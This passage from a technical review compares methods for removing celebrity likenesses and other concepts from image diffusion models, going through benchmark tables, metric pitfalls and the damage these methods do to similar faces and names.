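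This phase uses no retained images, which saves time but damages the model's images of the retained person. The second phase, replay, repairs that damage by training on the retained person's photos. For Stable Diffusion, the first phase lasts one epoch and acts on the outputs of two late U-Net blocks and the U-Net's final layer. Replay lasts nine epochs and uses a much lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

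Reimplementations of OUR should use the formula above, not the loss in the paper's pseudocode, which is the squared distance between new and old features. That distance is zero when training starts, so minimising it would hold the features in place. The pseudocode is probably a misprint, because the formula matches the written description.

A combined version, SalUn-OUR, adds SalUn's freezing of weights to protect the retained person.

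### Scores for the six models

The similarities in this table are ISM scores from ArcFace. For FID and BRISQUE, lower is better. The ± figures give the reported spread, which is missing for two of SFRon's scores.

| Model | Similarity to removed person | Similarity to retained person | FID | BRISQUE | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 101.82 ± 8.33 | 10.76 ± 1.38 | 937.50 |
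| SalUn | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 108.23 ± 7.25 | 15.15 ± 0.41 | 239.31 |
| Meta-Unlearning | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 122.76 ± 11.35 | 15.02 ± 2.03 | 485.31 |
| OUR | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.68 ± 0.01 | 110.31 ± 7.69 | 15.58 ± 3.90 | 110.25 |
| SalUn-OUR | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 103.55 ± 11.35 | 12.03 ± 3.82 | 113.83 |
| SFRon | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 0.59 ± 0.03 | 134.93 | 17.58 | 483.15 |

Xiao and colleagues write in their appendix that lower ISM values indicate better identity preservation, but they describe OUR's drop from 0.76 to 0.68 for the retained person as degradation. The second reading is correct, because a higher cosine similarity means a closer match. For the removed person, the best result is the one closest to the reference.

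### Why the right score is 0.13

The reference model was trained without images of the removed person, so it should not associate that person's face with the name, yet its images still have an average similarity of 0.13 to that person. By Cooper and Farid's figures, this score is not unusual for two strangers, if the two versions of ArcFace give comparable scores. An edited model that scored zero would be farther from the reference than OUR, which scored 0.16. Such a model might be drawing distorted faces, or faces that differ systematically from the target's.

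OUR and the reference differ by 0.03, and both scores have a spread of 0.02, so the difference could easily be noise. The other methods clearly left more of the person. SalUn (0.49) and SFRon (0.50) are above even 0.42, the threshold for one false match in a million based on Cooper and Farid's figures. SalUn-OUR scores 0.26, which is twice the reference's score and slightly above their threshold for one false match in 100.

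How much each method removed also depends on the original model's similarity score for the removed person, but the table has no row for that model. If it drew the removed person as well as the reference draws the retained one, the similarity had to fall from 0.76 to 0.13. On that assumption, OUR achieved 95% of the drop, SalUn-OUR 79%, Meta-Unlearning 62%, SalUn 43% and SFRon 41%.

The missing row for the original model also affects how to read the retained person's scores. The original model had to learn two faces and the reference only one, so the original may have scored slightly below 0.76 on the retained person before any edit. A gap of 0.02, like that of Meta-Unlearning and SalUn-OUR, might therefore not be damage from the edit. That explanation is less plausible for OUR's gap of 0.08 and SFRon's gap of 0.17.

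Freezing half of the weights improved OUR's score for the retained person by 0.06 but also raised the similarity to the removed person by 0.10. In discussing this result, Xiao and colleagues mention only the improvement. Fan and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they removed airplanes from a small image generator. With 90% of the weights free to change, the model forgot airplanes but its images got worse, and with only 10% free it still generated them.

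Measuring the reference model also prevents wrong assumptions about what a model should generate after forgetting. Huang and colleagues couldn't feasibly retrain one of their larger generators, so they simulated the reference by decoding random latents for prompts that named the forgotten class. By that standard, a perfect edit produces meaningless noise. But when they retrained a small generator without cats, it produced high-quality images with no cat features for the prompt "cat".

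### Which quality differences are real

When Moon and colleagues removed celebrities with seven methods, average FIDs on ordinary captions ranged from 13.0 to 23.7. Here even the retrained reference, which was never edited, scores above 100, so the high values come from the set-up.

Small samples are a likely cause, because they raise FID. CelebA-HQ has only about three photos per person, as grouped by Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many images they used to compute FID.

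SalUn-OUR's FID is 1.73 points worse than the reference's, SalUn's is 6.41 worse and OUR's is 8.49 worse, but these differences are uninformative because all three reported ranges overlap with the reference's. Meta-Unlearning's range, from 111.41 to 134.11, starts just above the reference's, which ends at 110.15. Meta-Unlearning and SalUn-OUR have exactly the same spread, 11.35, which may be a copying error.

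*Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models* (2024) suggests as a rule of thumb that FID differences above 1.0 are noticeable. By that rule, SalUn-OUR's difference of 1.73 would count as visible damage, although the reference's own score varies by far more than 1.73. The same paper found that SalUn often produced unacceptable FID scores in tests that included celebrities, so SalUn's moderate score in the two-person experiment may not carry over to other models.

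BRISQUE gives somewhat clearer results. SalUn scores 4.39 points worse than the reference, a gap well outside the spread of either model, and Meta-Unlearning's range also lies above the reference's. OUR has the worst average of the four methods in the main comparison, but its spread of 3.90 is too wide to tell whether it is really worse than the others.

SFRon did worst overall. The model still produced a strong likeness of the person it should have forgotten and lost much of the likeness it should have kept, so the two similarities differed by only 0.09. SFRon also had the highest FID and BRISQUE, and took about half as long as retraining. Xiao and colleagues conclude from example images that it mainly reduced image quality while preserving key facial features. A test that measured only changes in the pictures could have counted this damage as forgetting.

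The result is surprising because SFRon had done well on other tasks. When Huang and colleagues used it to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, a detector found three exposed body parts in images generated from a standard set of prompts, compared with 46 for SalUn and 1,799 for the unedited model.

Poor settings may explain part of the failure. Xiao and colleagues trained both SalUn and SFRon for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.000001, and state that their settings strictly follow the original designs. But Fan and colleagues trained SalUn on Stable Diffusion for five epochs at a learning rate ten times higher. At that rate, SalUn might have removed more of the face, while possibly damaging images of the retained person more. The table therefore compares the methods only at particular settings, and better tuning could change their ranking.

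### One score for both goals

OUR forgot more and SalUn-OUR retained more, so choosing between them requires some way to weigh the two goals. A common choice is the tug-of-war score, which *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) introduced for image classifiers. It compares the edited model's accuracy with the retrained model's on the forget set, the retain set and a test set:

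$$\mathrm{ToW} = \prod_{D}\big(1-|a_u(D)-a_r(D)|\big)$$

Here $a_u(D)$ and $a_r(D)$ are the accuracies of the edited and retrained models on the set $D$. An edited model that matches the retrained model's accuracy on all three sets scores 1. Later papers such as *LoReUn* (2025) use the same formula.

Xiao and colleagues print a different version, which divides each gap by the retrained model's value. This can't work for some of their own classification tests, because a classifier retrained without a class has zero accuracy on that class, so the formula would divide by zero. They still report scores for those tests, so they presumably calculated them another way.

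They don't apply the score to faces, but their table has the numbers to do it. If we keep the original formula and replace the accuracies with the two similarities, OUR's gaps of 0.03 and 0.08 give a score of $0.97 \times 0.92 = 0.89$. The next table has the results for both versions.

| Model | Score with plain gaps | Score with gaps divided by the reference's value |
|---|---|---|
| OUR | 0.89 | 0.69 |
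| SalUn-OUR | 0.85 | 0 |
| Meta-Unlearning | 0.74 | −0.82 |
| SalUn | 0.61 | −1.65 |
| SFRon | 0.52 | −1.43 |

SalUn-OUR is a close second in one column but scores zero in the other. Its similarity to the removed person is 0.26, which is 0.13 above the reference's value of 0.13, so the first factor is $1 - 0.13/0.13 = 0$. This makes the score zero regardless of the method's result for the retained person.

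The divided version also ranks SFRon above SalUn, although SFRon does worse on both the forgotten and the retained person. The first factor is negative for both methods, and SFRon's greater damage to the retained person shrinks the second factor, which brings the product closer to zero. When the first factor is negative, more damage to what the model should keep can therefore raise its score.

The plain version avoids this problem, but its scale is misleading for faces. A model that forgot nothing and drew both people at 0.76 would have gaps of 0.63 and 0 and still score 0.37. SFRon's 0.52 is therefore much closer to no forgetting than it appears.

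Even the order of the top two depends on how many people the test covers. With two retained people, each with the same gap as the one in the experiment, the formula would multiply by the retention factor twice. OUR would then score $0.97 \times 0.92^2 = 0.82$ and SalUn-OUR $0.87 \times 0.98^2 = 0.84$. Reporting the two similarities separately is better because it lets readers decide how much weight to give forgetting.

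The two models can also differ internally despite a high score. *AI Engram* (2026) uses the tug-of-war score to choose each method's settings, but it also measures internal features because a model may retain information that doesn't show in its outputs.

### How far a two-person test reaches

The experiment does establish two findings that each need only a single example. A method can leave a strong likeness of someone when a model that never learned the face under that name would not, and in one case an edit matched the reference's forgetting score and took 12% as long.

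This experiment with two people can't give a typical size for the trade-off. Some faces are easier to remove than others, and the spread in the table doesn't measure how the scores would vary across many pairs of people. The two people also look different from each other, which probably makes it easier to remove one without damaging the other's likeness. Nobody measured whether the edited models could still draw the thousands of other people that the original Stable Diffusion can, so OUR might have damaged their likenesses more or less than the retained person's.

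Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues tested PIU on 50 people, which gives much better evidence about variation between faces. But they had no reference model retrained without the target, so we can't tell from their results how low the similarity would have been if Arc2Face had never trained on that person.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also old and small by current standards, and fine-tuning it on a few photos differs from training on a web-scale collection. A face learned in 50 epochs of fine-tuning may be easier to separate from everything else the model learned than a face learned from thousands of captioned pictures alongside films, events and other people.

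A developer could just retrain a model this small. OUR saved less than 14 minutes compared with training the reference model, and the reference is by definition the better result. The saving would matter much more for a web-scale model, but replay would then have to preserve the model's ability to draw everyone else, using images of far more than one retained person.

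## How seven methods compare when the target is a celebrity

Tests on celebrities rarely have a retrained reference, so they compare each edited model with the original. The broadest of these, the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (Moon et al., ICCV 2025), applies the same tests to seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Ten people and 16,000 prompts for each

The ten celebrities are the actors Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt, Leonardo DiCaprio, Emma Watson and Angelina Jolie, the singers Taylor Swift, Lady Gaga and Ariana Grande, the footballer David Beckham and the businessman Elon Musk. The original model draws all of them fairly reliably. The share of images in which the GIPHY detector recognised the right person ranged from 52% for Lady Gaga to 74% for Taylor Swift.

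For each celebrity, a language model first listed 15 kinds of detail that a picture might include, such as clothing, posture and lighting. It then wrote about 10,000 prompts per person, each describing a scene that combined up to three of these. In one, Ariana Grande leans on a sports car with the wind in her hair. Translating 1,000 of the prompts into five languages added 5,000, and another 1,000 came from an automated attack. The celebrity prompts printed in the paper all include the name, so the main test probably has few prompts that describe the person without naming them.

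The seven methods are SLD, concept ablation, ESD, UCE, Selective Amnesia, MACE and Receler, a successor to ESD that trains a small added module. SLD does not change the model's weights. For each of the other six, Moon and colleagues made a separate edited model for every celebrity. They mostly kept the published settings, but trained concept ablation for longer and at a higher learning rate, with "middle aged man" or "middle aged woman" as the anchor.

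The table gives averages over the ten people. FID and ImageReward use images generated from 30,000 ordinary COCO captions, while the aesthetic score uses images generated from the prompts that name the target. ImageReward estimates how well people would think an image fits its prompt.

| Model | Target recognised | FID | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Related words still drawn | Target recognised, translated prompts | Computing time (minutes) |
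|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.8% | 13.20 | 5.43 | 0.17 | 48.2% | 68.6% | – |
| SLD | 1.2% | 15.75 | 5.26 | 0.06 | 37.8% | 1.0% | 0 |
| Concept ablation | 2.2% | 13.92 | 5.41 | 0.10 | 42.9% | 12.8% | 60 |
| ESD | 8.5% | 14.00 | 5.34 | −0.01 | 20.4% | 7.1% | 106 |
| UCE | 0.1% | 13.71 | 5.37 | 0.21 | 37.1% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2% | 23.65 | 5.16 | −0.20 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 28,585 |
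| Receler | 0.8% | 13.92 | 5.30 | 0.05 | 23.0% | 0.8% | 100 |
| MACE | 0.2% | 12.98 | 5.43 | 0.01 | 24.1% | 0.2% | 137 |

### Forgetting was the easy part

On average, every method reduced the target's share of images to below 10%, and all but ESD reduced it to 2.2% or less. ESD averaged 8.5%, but its results varied widely between people. After ESD was applied, the detector still found Leonardo DiCaprio in 21% of images and Emma Watson in 15%, but Lady Gaga in only 4%.

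Concept ablation did far better here than in *EMMA*, where the target still appeared in 29% of images when the prompt used the plain name. The stronger training settings here may explain much of the difference. The two benchmarks tested different versions of the method, so their results don't really conflict.

Because the methods differ so little in forgetting, their side effects matter more when choosing between them. Selective Amnesia had the worst side effects. Its FID was 23.65, far above the original model's 13.20, and varied with the person removed, from 19.1 for Brad Pitt to 26.8 for Ariana Grande. It also took 476 hours (almost 20 days) per person on one graphics card, mostly to calculate the Fisher information and train for 200 epochs.

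UCE performed best overall at removing a single celebrity. It left the target in one image in a thousand, took about six seconds, and scored higher on ImageReward than the original model. Moon and colleagues conclude that no method is best at everything, but they are also considering artists' styles, characters and unsafe content. UCE was much weaker on styles, which still appeared in 36% of images.

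Some methods removed other parts of the prompt from the image along with the person. The original model drew 54% of the other things mentioned in the prompts for Brad Pitt. It drew only 36% of them after Receler removed him, but 63% after concept ablation.

The computing times are hard to compare with those from other studies. MACE took over two hours here but 91 seconds in *EMMA*. The longer time includes preparing the training data, which may explain some of the difference.

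### An unchanged FID can hide damage

MACE has the best FID in the table, slightly better than the original model's. Lu and colleagues saw similar improvements in their own tests of MACE but gave them little weight, because this kind of fine-tuning raises or lowers FID with no consistent pattern. They consider FID acceptable if it stays within a reasonable range.

MACE does less well on the test of related words. For each celebrity, Moon and colleagues took the 100 entries in WordNet, an English dictionary database, that CLIP rated closest to the name. The edited model then generated ten images for each entry, using the prompt "a photo of" followed by the word. The original model's images showed what the word means 48.2% of the time, and MACE halved that to 24.1%.

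These related concepts are dictionary words, such as "prince" and "rapper" for Taylor Swift. The original model drew a rapper in all ten images, but after MACE removed Swift, it drew one in two. For "prince", the count fell from ten to one. The test therefore shows damage to concepts near the target's name, but it doesn't measure whether the model can still draw other celebrities, because none of the concepts are other people.

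FID probably misses this damage because few COCO captions contain words close to a celebrity's name.

The size of the effect is uncertain because two of the paper's tables conflict. The figures above come from the main table. A more detailed table in the appendix lists those same figures under artists' styles and gives different ones for celebrities, with 69.8% for the original model and 46.9% for MACE. The two categories must be swapped in one of the tables.

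The swap matters most for UCE. In the main table, its score for celebrities drops from 48.2% to 37.1%, while in the appendix it stays at 69.6%, almost the same as the original model's. The main table seems more likely to be right, because UCE removed celebrities almost completely but weakened styles much less, so one would expect more side effects for celebrities. The Taylor Swift examples also support the main table, since UCE reduced "prince" from ten images to seven and "rapper" from ten to six, but they aren't conclusive because the researchers chose them by hand.

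MACE improved its FID but lost about a third or a half of the related words, depending on which figures are right. Concept ablation preserved these words well in both tables, while Selective Amnesia lost about four fifths of them.

### Translated prompts and automated attacks

A celebrity's name usually stays the same in Spanish or German, so translating a prompt mostly changes the words around it. The original model drew the right person slightly more often from translated prompts than from English ones. Most edits worked about as well in the other languages as in English.

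Concept ablation was the exception, and two people account for most of its rise from 2.2% with English prompts to 12.8% with translated ones. Taylor Swift's share went from 2% to 44%, and Tom Cruise's from 0.5% to 37.5%, so a developer who tested only in English would have considered both removals successful. None of the other eight people exceeded 10%. Swift's figure was above 40% in Spanish, French and German, so a single bad translation can't be the cause.

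The attack prompts come from Ring-A-Bell, which starts with random text and adjusts it until CLIP's text encoder places it close to the target's name. These prompts made the original model draw the celebrity in 43.7% of images, but no edited model did so in more than 4.6%. Moon and colleagues suggest that attacks of this kind can check whether the concept is gone from the model's parameters. That seems to overstate what these attacks can show, because Ring-A-Bell optimises its prompts against the text encoder and never against the edited model. An attacker who had the edited weights could search for prompts that work on that model.

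### From one person to a hundred

A company that receives removal requests will rarely need to remove just one person. Lu and colleagues tested removing one, five, ten and 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used a set of 200 celebrities, with 100 who could be erased and 100 who had to stay.

After MACE had removed all 100, the detector recognised 4.31% of the erased people's images and 84.56% of the retained people's. The harmonic mean of erasure and retention, $H_c$, is then

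$$H_c = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{1-0.0431}+\dfrac{1}{0.8456}} = \frac{2}{1.045+1.183} \approx 0.898$$

An ordinary average would be almost the same as the harmonic mean here, at 0.901. The two differ more when a method does well on only one of the measures being averaged. A model that still drew all 200 people recognisably would have an ordinary average of 0.5, which could be mistaken for partial success, but a harmonic mean of 0.

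Most of MACE's shortfall comes from the people it should have kept. The detector failed to recognise the kept people in about 15% of their images, while it still recognised the erased people in only about 4% of theirs.

Three of the older methods, Forget-Me-Not, concept ablation and SLD, erased too little when given many people at once, and they scored high on retained celebrities because they changed so little. UCE, another older method, erased more, but its results for retained people worsened quickly once there were more than ten names to erase. Its FID and CLIP score on ordinary captions also moved outside a reasonable range when only 100 names were protected.

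UCE's excellent result for one celebrity is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a hundred, because each extra name requires another edit to the same matrices. The same was true of the artists in UCE's own tests.

Several later papers reuse the design with 200 celebrities. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) reports the highest score among them. Its method edits the text vectors of each prompt before generation, without changing the model's weights. *SELECT* (2025) keeps existing removal methods but chooses a separate anchor for each celebrity instead of using "a person" for all of them. It tests this with MACE and SPEED, a newer method.

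| Method | Harmonic mean | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Receler | 44.1% | *Semantic Surgery* |
| UCE | 55.4% | *Semantic Surgery* |
| SPEED, one generic anchor | 82.0% | *SELECT* |
| SPEED, separate anchors | 88.0% | *SELECT* |
| MACE, separate anchors | 86.3% | *SELECT* |
| MACE, one generic anchor | 87.3% | *SELECT* |
| MACE, original test | 89.8% | Lu and colleagues |
| Semantic Surgery | 96.5% | *Semantic Surgery* |

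Semantic Surgery scored 96.5%. The detector recognised the erased people in about 0.5% of their images and the retained people in 93.6% of theirs, and FID on ordinary captions rose only from 14.06 to 14.45. On these measures, the method nearly eliminates the trade-off between erasing people and preserving the model's other output. But it doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who has downloaded the model can skip the removal step and generate all 100 people again.

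Separate anchors raised SPEED's score by six points and lowered MACE's by one. With MACE, they improved erasure but slightly reduced recognition of the retained people.

The table also shows how much a score can shift between studies. MACE's score in its own paper is 2.5 points higher than its score in *SELECT* with a generic anchor, so a lead of one or two points across papers means little. SPEED has the best overall score for erasing up to 100 celebrities in its own paper, *SPEED* (2025), but it trails MACE in *SELECT* when both use one generic anchor.

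Two other papers report improvements on MACE. *Set You Straight* (2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase all 100 people and reports a higher harmonic mean than any other method it compares, as well as the share of images with a clearly recognisable face. *Bi-Erasing* (2025) adds its own training to MACE and keeps recognition of retained celebrities above 95%, however many people it erases. MACE alone scored 84.6% in the original test with 100 people erased.

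Researchers have also continued to work on removing one person at a time. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), a method called CARE erased Bruce Lee while changing pictures of four other celebrities less than an earlier method, AdaVD, did.

### Models that draw in a few steps

Developers increasingly use distilled image models, which produce similar results in two to eight denoising steps instead of dozens. These models determine an image's content almost immediately, so an edit has few later steps in which to change it.

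Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed the likenesses of Angelina Jolie and Brad Pitt from two of these models, DreamShaper V7 and V8. Both derive from Stable Diffusion, so the experiment tests unlearning with faster generation more than with a new kind of network.

CePU, the paper's own method, learns from pairs of pictures. The model draws Jolie, and an editing procedure then turns her into an unspecified woman while keeping the pose and background. Training makes the model favour the second picture when the prompt names Jolie.

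Earlier methods of this type compare noise predictions, which no longer correspond neatly to the finished image in many few-step models. CePU compares finished images instead. Let $f_\theta(z_t,c)$ be the final result that the model predicts from a noisy latent $z_t$. The method adds the same noise to a picture at two slightly different strengths, $t$ and $s$, and measures how far the two predictions disagree, relative to the original model with weights $\theta^*$:

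$$\Delta = \big\|f_\theta(z_t,c)-f_\theta(z_s,c)\big\|^2 - \big\|f_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-f_{\theta^*}(z_s,c)\big\|^2$$

Writing $\Delta^+$ for the substitute picture and $\Delta^-$ for the picture of Jolie, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta^+-\Delta^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start both differences are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training brings $\Delta^+$ to −0.01 and $\Delta^-$ to 0.01, then with $\beta=100$ the value in the outer brackets is 2, and the loss drops to 0.13. The model's predictions now agree better for the unspecified woman and worse for Jolie. A second term keeps the model close to the original on prompts such as "a woman", but nothing in the training protects other named people.

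The test used 64 new prompts for the target and 64 images of each of four other celebrities: Gal Gadot, Scarlett Johansson, Bradley Cooper and Jake Gyllenhaal. The GIPHY detector scored both groups. LPIPS measured how much the images changed when the prompts mentioned only a man or a woman. All models used four steps and no classifier-free guidance. The next table gives the results for DreamShaper V8.

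| Method | Jolie recognised | Others recognised | LPIPS | Pitt recognised | Others recognised | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.9% | 68.0% | 0 | 57.8% | 68.0% | 0 |
| Concept ablation | 0% | 13.3% | 0.272 | 0% | 11.7% | 0.281 |
| ESD-x | 0% | 20.3% | 0.108 | 0% | 21.1% | 0.119 |
| UCE | 0% | 26.2% | 0.235 | 0% | 26.6% | 0.205 |
| FADE | 0% | 23.0% | 0.065 | 0% | 40.2% | 0.055 |
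| SafetyDPO | 0% | 32.8% | 0.060 | 1.6% | 46.9% | 0.041 |
| SAFREE | 0% | 44.9% | 0.258 | 9.4% | 55.1% | 0.262 |
| CePU | 0% | 55.1% | 0.029 | 0% | 58.6% | 0.029 |

Concept ablation, ESD-x and UCE removed both targets but also removed most of the other celebrities. UCE's result is the most surprising, because in *EMMA* it had left recognition of randomly chosen celebrities intact. Few-step generation may make its edits more harmful, or the settings may have been poorly suited to these models. CePU kept far more of the other likenesses, though it still lost about ten percentage points.

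CePU was less thorough on DreamShaper V7, where the detector still found Jolie in 12 of 64 images and Pitt in five. With FADE, which is designed to protect neighbouring concepts, the detector found neither of them on that model, but FADE kept fewer of the other celebrities than CePU did. Raising $\beta$ or the weight of the second term makes CePU preserve more of the model but forget less of the target, so the method improves the trade-off without removing it. The samples are also small, and even zero detections in 64 images are compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%.

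Patel and colleagues also report a harmonic mean, calculated as in MACE's test, but with a much higher baseline. The unedited V8 model scores 49.6% for Jolie because it often fails to draw her. UCE's edit lowers the score to 41.5%, and CePU's raises it to 71.0%. In MACE's test, the unedited model would score close to zero because it drew the chosen celebrities very reliably. A score of 50%, which is almost no improvement for Jolie, would have been substantial progress in that test.

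A developer could instead edit the slow base model and then distil it. Patel and colleagues tried both routes for removing nudity, with a different removal method for each. Editing first and distilling afterwards left 20 detections of exposed body parts, and editing the distilled model directly left 19, compared with about 290 before removal. The direct route took 15 minutes instead of more than 24 hours. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison for faces.

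### FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 differ more from the models in most of these tests because they use transformers instead of a U-Net and predict a velocity instead of noise. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) find in *GEM* that the few existing adaptations of removal methods to such models either leave harmful content in place or erase too much.

The strongest earlier method for FLUX, EraseFlow, works with whole sequences of denoising steps. It generates an image of the anchor, then trains the model to consider every step of that sequence likely when the prompt names the target. Grebe and colleagues show that, after some approximations, this amounts to a familiar loss:

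$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{target}})-v_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_{\text{anchor}})\big\|^2$$

This is essentially concept ablation's objective with velocities $v$ in place of noise predictions. GEM combines this pull towards the anchor with a push away from the target, like ESD's, and concentrates training on the steps that most affect the result. It is more than four times as fast as earlier iterative methods.

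GEM's gain over EraseFlow is largest for other celebrities. In GEM's tests on protecting people and characters, average recognition of celebrities the model was meant to keep rose from 16.7% with EraseFlow to as much as 74.7% with GEM. GEM also lowered the rate of unsafe images more than EraseFlow did, by a further 17 percentage points for nudity and 15 for gore.

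## Damage to people who resemble the target

Nearly every retention score in the celebrity tests, including GEM's 74.7%, is an average over the retained celebrities. If a developer removes Barack Obama, the removal will probably do the most damage to the model's images of people it associates with him, such as Joe Biden, and of people with a similar face. Readers can learn little about either group from an average over unrelated film stars.

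### Similar faces and similar names

The model uses the same weights to generate every face, so an edit that suppresses the target's heavy eyebrows or narrow jaw can alter those features in images of other people.

Removing one person's likeness can damage lookalikes even in a generator that uses no names. Tok tested an adapter that redirects one face to another in Arc2Face. After the edit, the recogniser correctly matched about 98% of the images of randomly chosen people, but only 80% of those of the target's three nearest neighbours. Tok does not report these figures for the unedited generator, and lookalikes are easy to confuse with one another anyway, so the edit may not explain the whole gap.

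In a model that takes prompts, damage also spreads through people's names. The text encoder gives similar vectors to names that occur in similar captions, and an edit that changes how the model handles one vector tends to affect those close to it. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between these vectors for 100 celebrities at layer 9 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. It was 0.460 for Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, 0.394 for Obama and Biden, 0.401 for Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and 0.506 for Scarlett Johansson and Natalie Portman.

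Obama and Biden don't look alike, but they share a role, so suits, flags and podiums appear in pictures of both. A face recogniser wouldn't match Biden to Obama, and a text encoder wouldn't necessarily place an unknown lookalike near Obama. Removing Obama from a model could damage its images of Biden but not the lookalike, or the reverse, so a test needs both people who share the target's role and people who share his facial features.

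### Spillover in objects and artists

The most systematic evidence on damage to related concepts comes from tests on concepts other than celebrities. For *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts grouped by how they relate to the one removed. A related concept may look like the removed one (a tiger and a cat), belong to the same category, be an artist with a similar style, or form a fixed pair with it (sun and moon).

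Five methods removed concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and CLIP then classified the images that the edited models generated. The table shows how often CLIP's label matched the concept named in the prompt.

| Method | Removed objects | Similar objects | Removed artists | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
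| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| AdvUn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

UCE preserved similar concepts best but removed the fewest target objects. Receler removed the most but lost two thirds of the similar artists. Erasing one half of a fixed pair, whose words merely go together, also lowered recognition of the other half from 88.5% to between 57.5% and 86.1%, depending on the method. This may be the closest result to the case of Ronaldo and Messi, whose names often appear in the same captions.

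Images that still showed the right subject often looked worse, with misplaced limbs or a loss of sharpness. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of images of concepts that the edit should not have changed. Each pair had one image from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE. The participants preferred the quality of the original model's images and found fewer distortions in them.

One possible remedy is to add similar concepts to the list of those to preserve. Amara and colleagues tried this while removing "cat", adding tiger, panther and other similar animals one at a time. Images of these animals improved, though not to their original quality, and the cat gradually came back. Protecting unrelated things such as a house or a boat didn't prevent the damage. The evidence consists of example images, but these results are what one would expect from UCE's least-squares formula when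 a target and its neighbour have similar vectors.

The damage seems to stay local. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested seven anchors for each concept, from a synonym to an empty prompt, and only a few other concepts changed much with any of them. Other concepts were best preserved when the anchor was closely related to the erased concept, such as another member of the same class. For faces, though, Tok found that a very close anchor leaves the target recognisable.

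Local damage is easy to miss with a general quality score. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods of removing Snoopy. FID on ordinary captions ranged only from 19.3 to 27.7, but FID on images of Pikachu ranged from 19.7 with the paper's own method to 91.8 with MACE.

### Counterfactual Feature Steering

Counterfactual Feature Steering (CFS), which Shivam and colleagues published in November 2026, tries to avoid harming the likenesses of people who resemble the target by measuring how much of the target a prompt contains and removing only that much. A small program alters the text encoder's output at layer 9 each time someone enters a prompt, leaving the U-Net and the text encoder's weights unchanged. Because anyone who controls the code can switch the program off, CFS suits a company that runs the model on its own servers.

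The vectors at layer 9 mix many meanings together. CFS separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector $h$ as a longer list of numbers $z$, called features, of which only a few are active at once:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h+b)\big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest ones. A second matrix, $W_{\text{dec}}$, turns the features back into an ordinary vector. Ideally, one feature would respond to politicians and another to Obama in particular. Training the autoencoder on celebrity prompts took about two hours, and the same autoencoder served for every target.

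To find the features that belong to a target, CFS compares the prompts that name the person with all the others. It gives each feature $i$ a score:

$$S_i = \frac{\mu_i^f-\lambda_r\,\mu_i^r}{\sigma_i^f+\sigma_i^r}$$

Here $\mu_i^f$ and $\sigma_i^f$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the target's prompts, and $\mu_i^r$ and $\sigma_i^r$ are those in the other prompts. CFS keeps the 48 features with the highest scores. With the chosen $\lambda_r$ of 0.1, a feature that is equally active for everyone can still get a high score. This does little harm, because the next step subtracts the two means, which cancels such a feature. The *target direction* $\hat d$ is the vector from the average for other people to the average for the target, scaled to length 1. CFS computes a separate direction for each position in the prompt.

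When a new prompt arrives, CFS measures how far its features lie in that direction and removes the excess:

$$\alpha = \max\big((z-\mu^r)\cdot\hat d,\;0\big), \qquad z' = z - s\,\alpha\,\hat d$$

The strength $s$ lies between 0 and 1. At $s=1$ the features move back to the boundary where they are no more target-like than other people's average, and the formula never moves them past it. Shivam and colleagues call this a bounded projection. The decoder then converts the change in the features into a change in $h$.

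Suppose only two features matter, with averages of $(2, 3)$ in other people's prompts and $(5, 7)$ in Obama's. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat d = (0.6, 0.8)$. A new prompt with Obama's name gives $(9, 4)$. Relative to the others' average this is $(7, 1)$, and

$$\alpha = 7\times 0.6 + 1\times 0.8 = 5$$

At full strength, CFS subtracts $5\times(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$ and leaves $(6, 0)$. The subtraction doesn't change the component at right angles to the target direction, which perhaps represents the setting or the style.

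A prompt for Biden might give $(3, 1)$. Relative to the average, this is $(1, -2)$, and its dot product with $\hat d$ is −1, so $\alpha$ is zero and CFS changes nothing. If the prompt gave $(3, 4)$ instead, the dot product would be 1.4 and CFS would subtract $(0.84, 1.12)$. CFS therefore still removes something from a neighbour who shares some of Obama's features. Subtracting a fixed $(3, 4)$ from every prompt would do far more damage in both cases.

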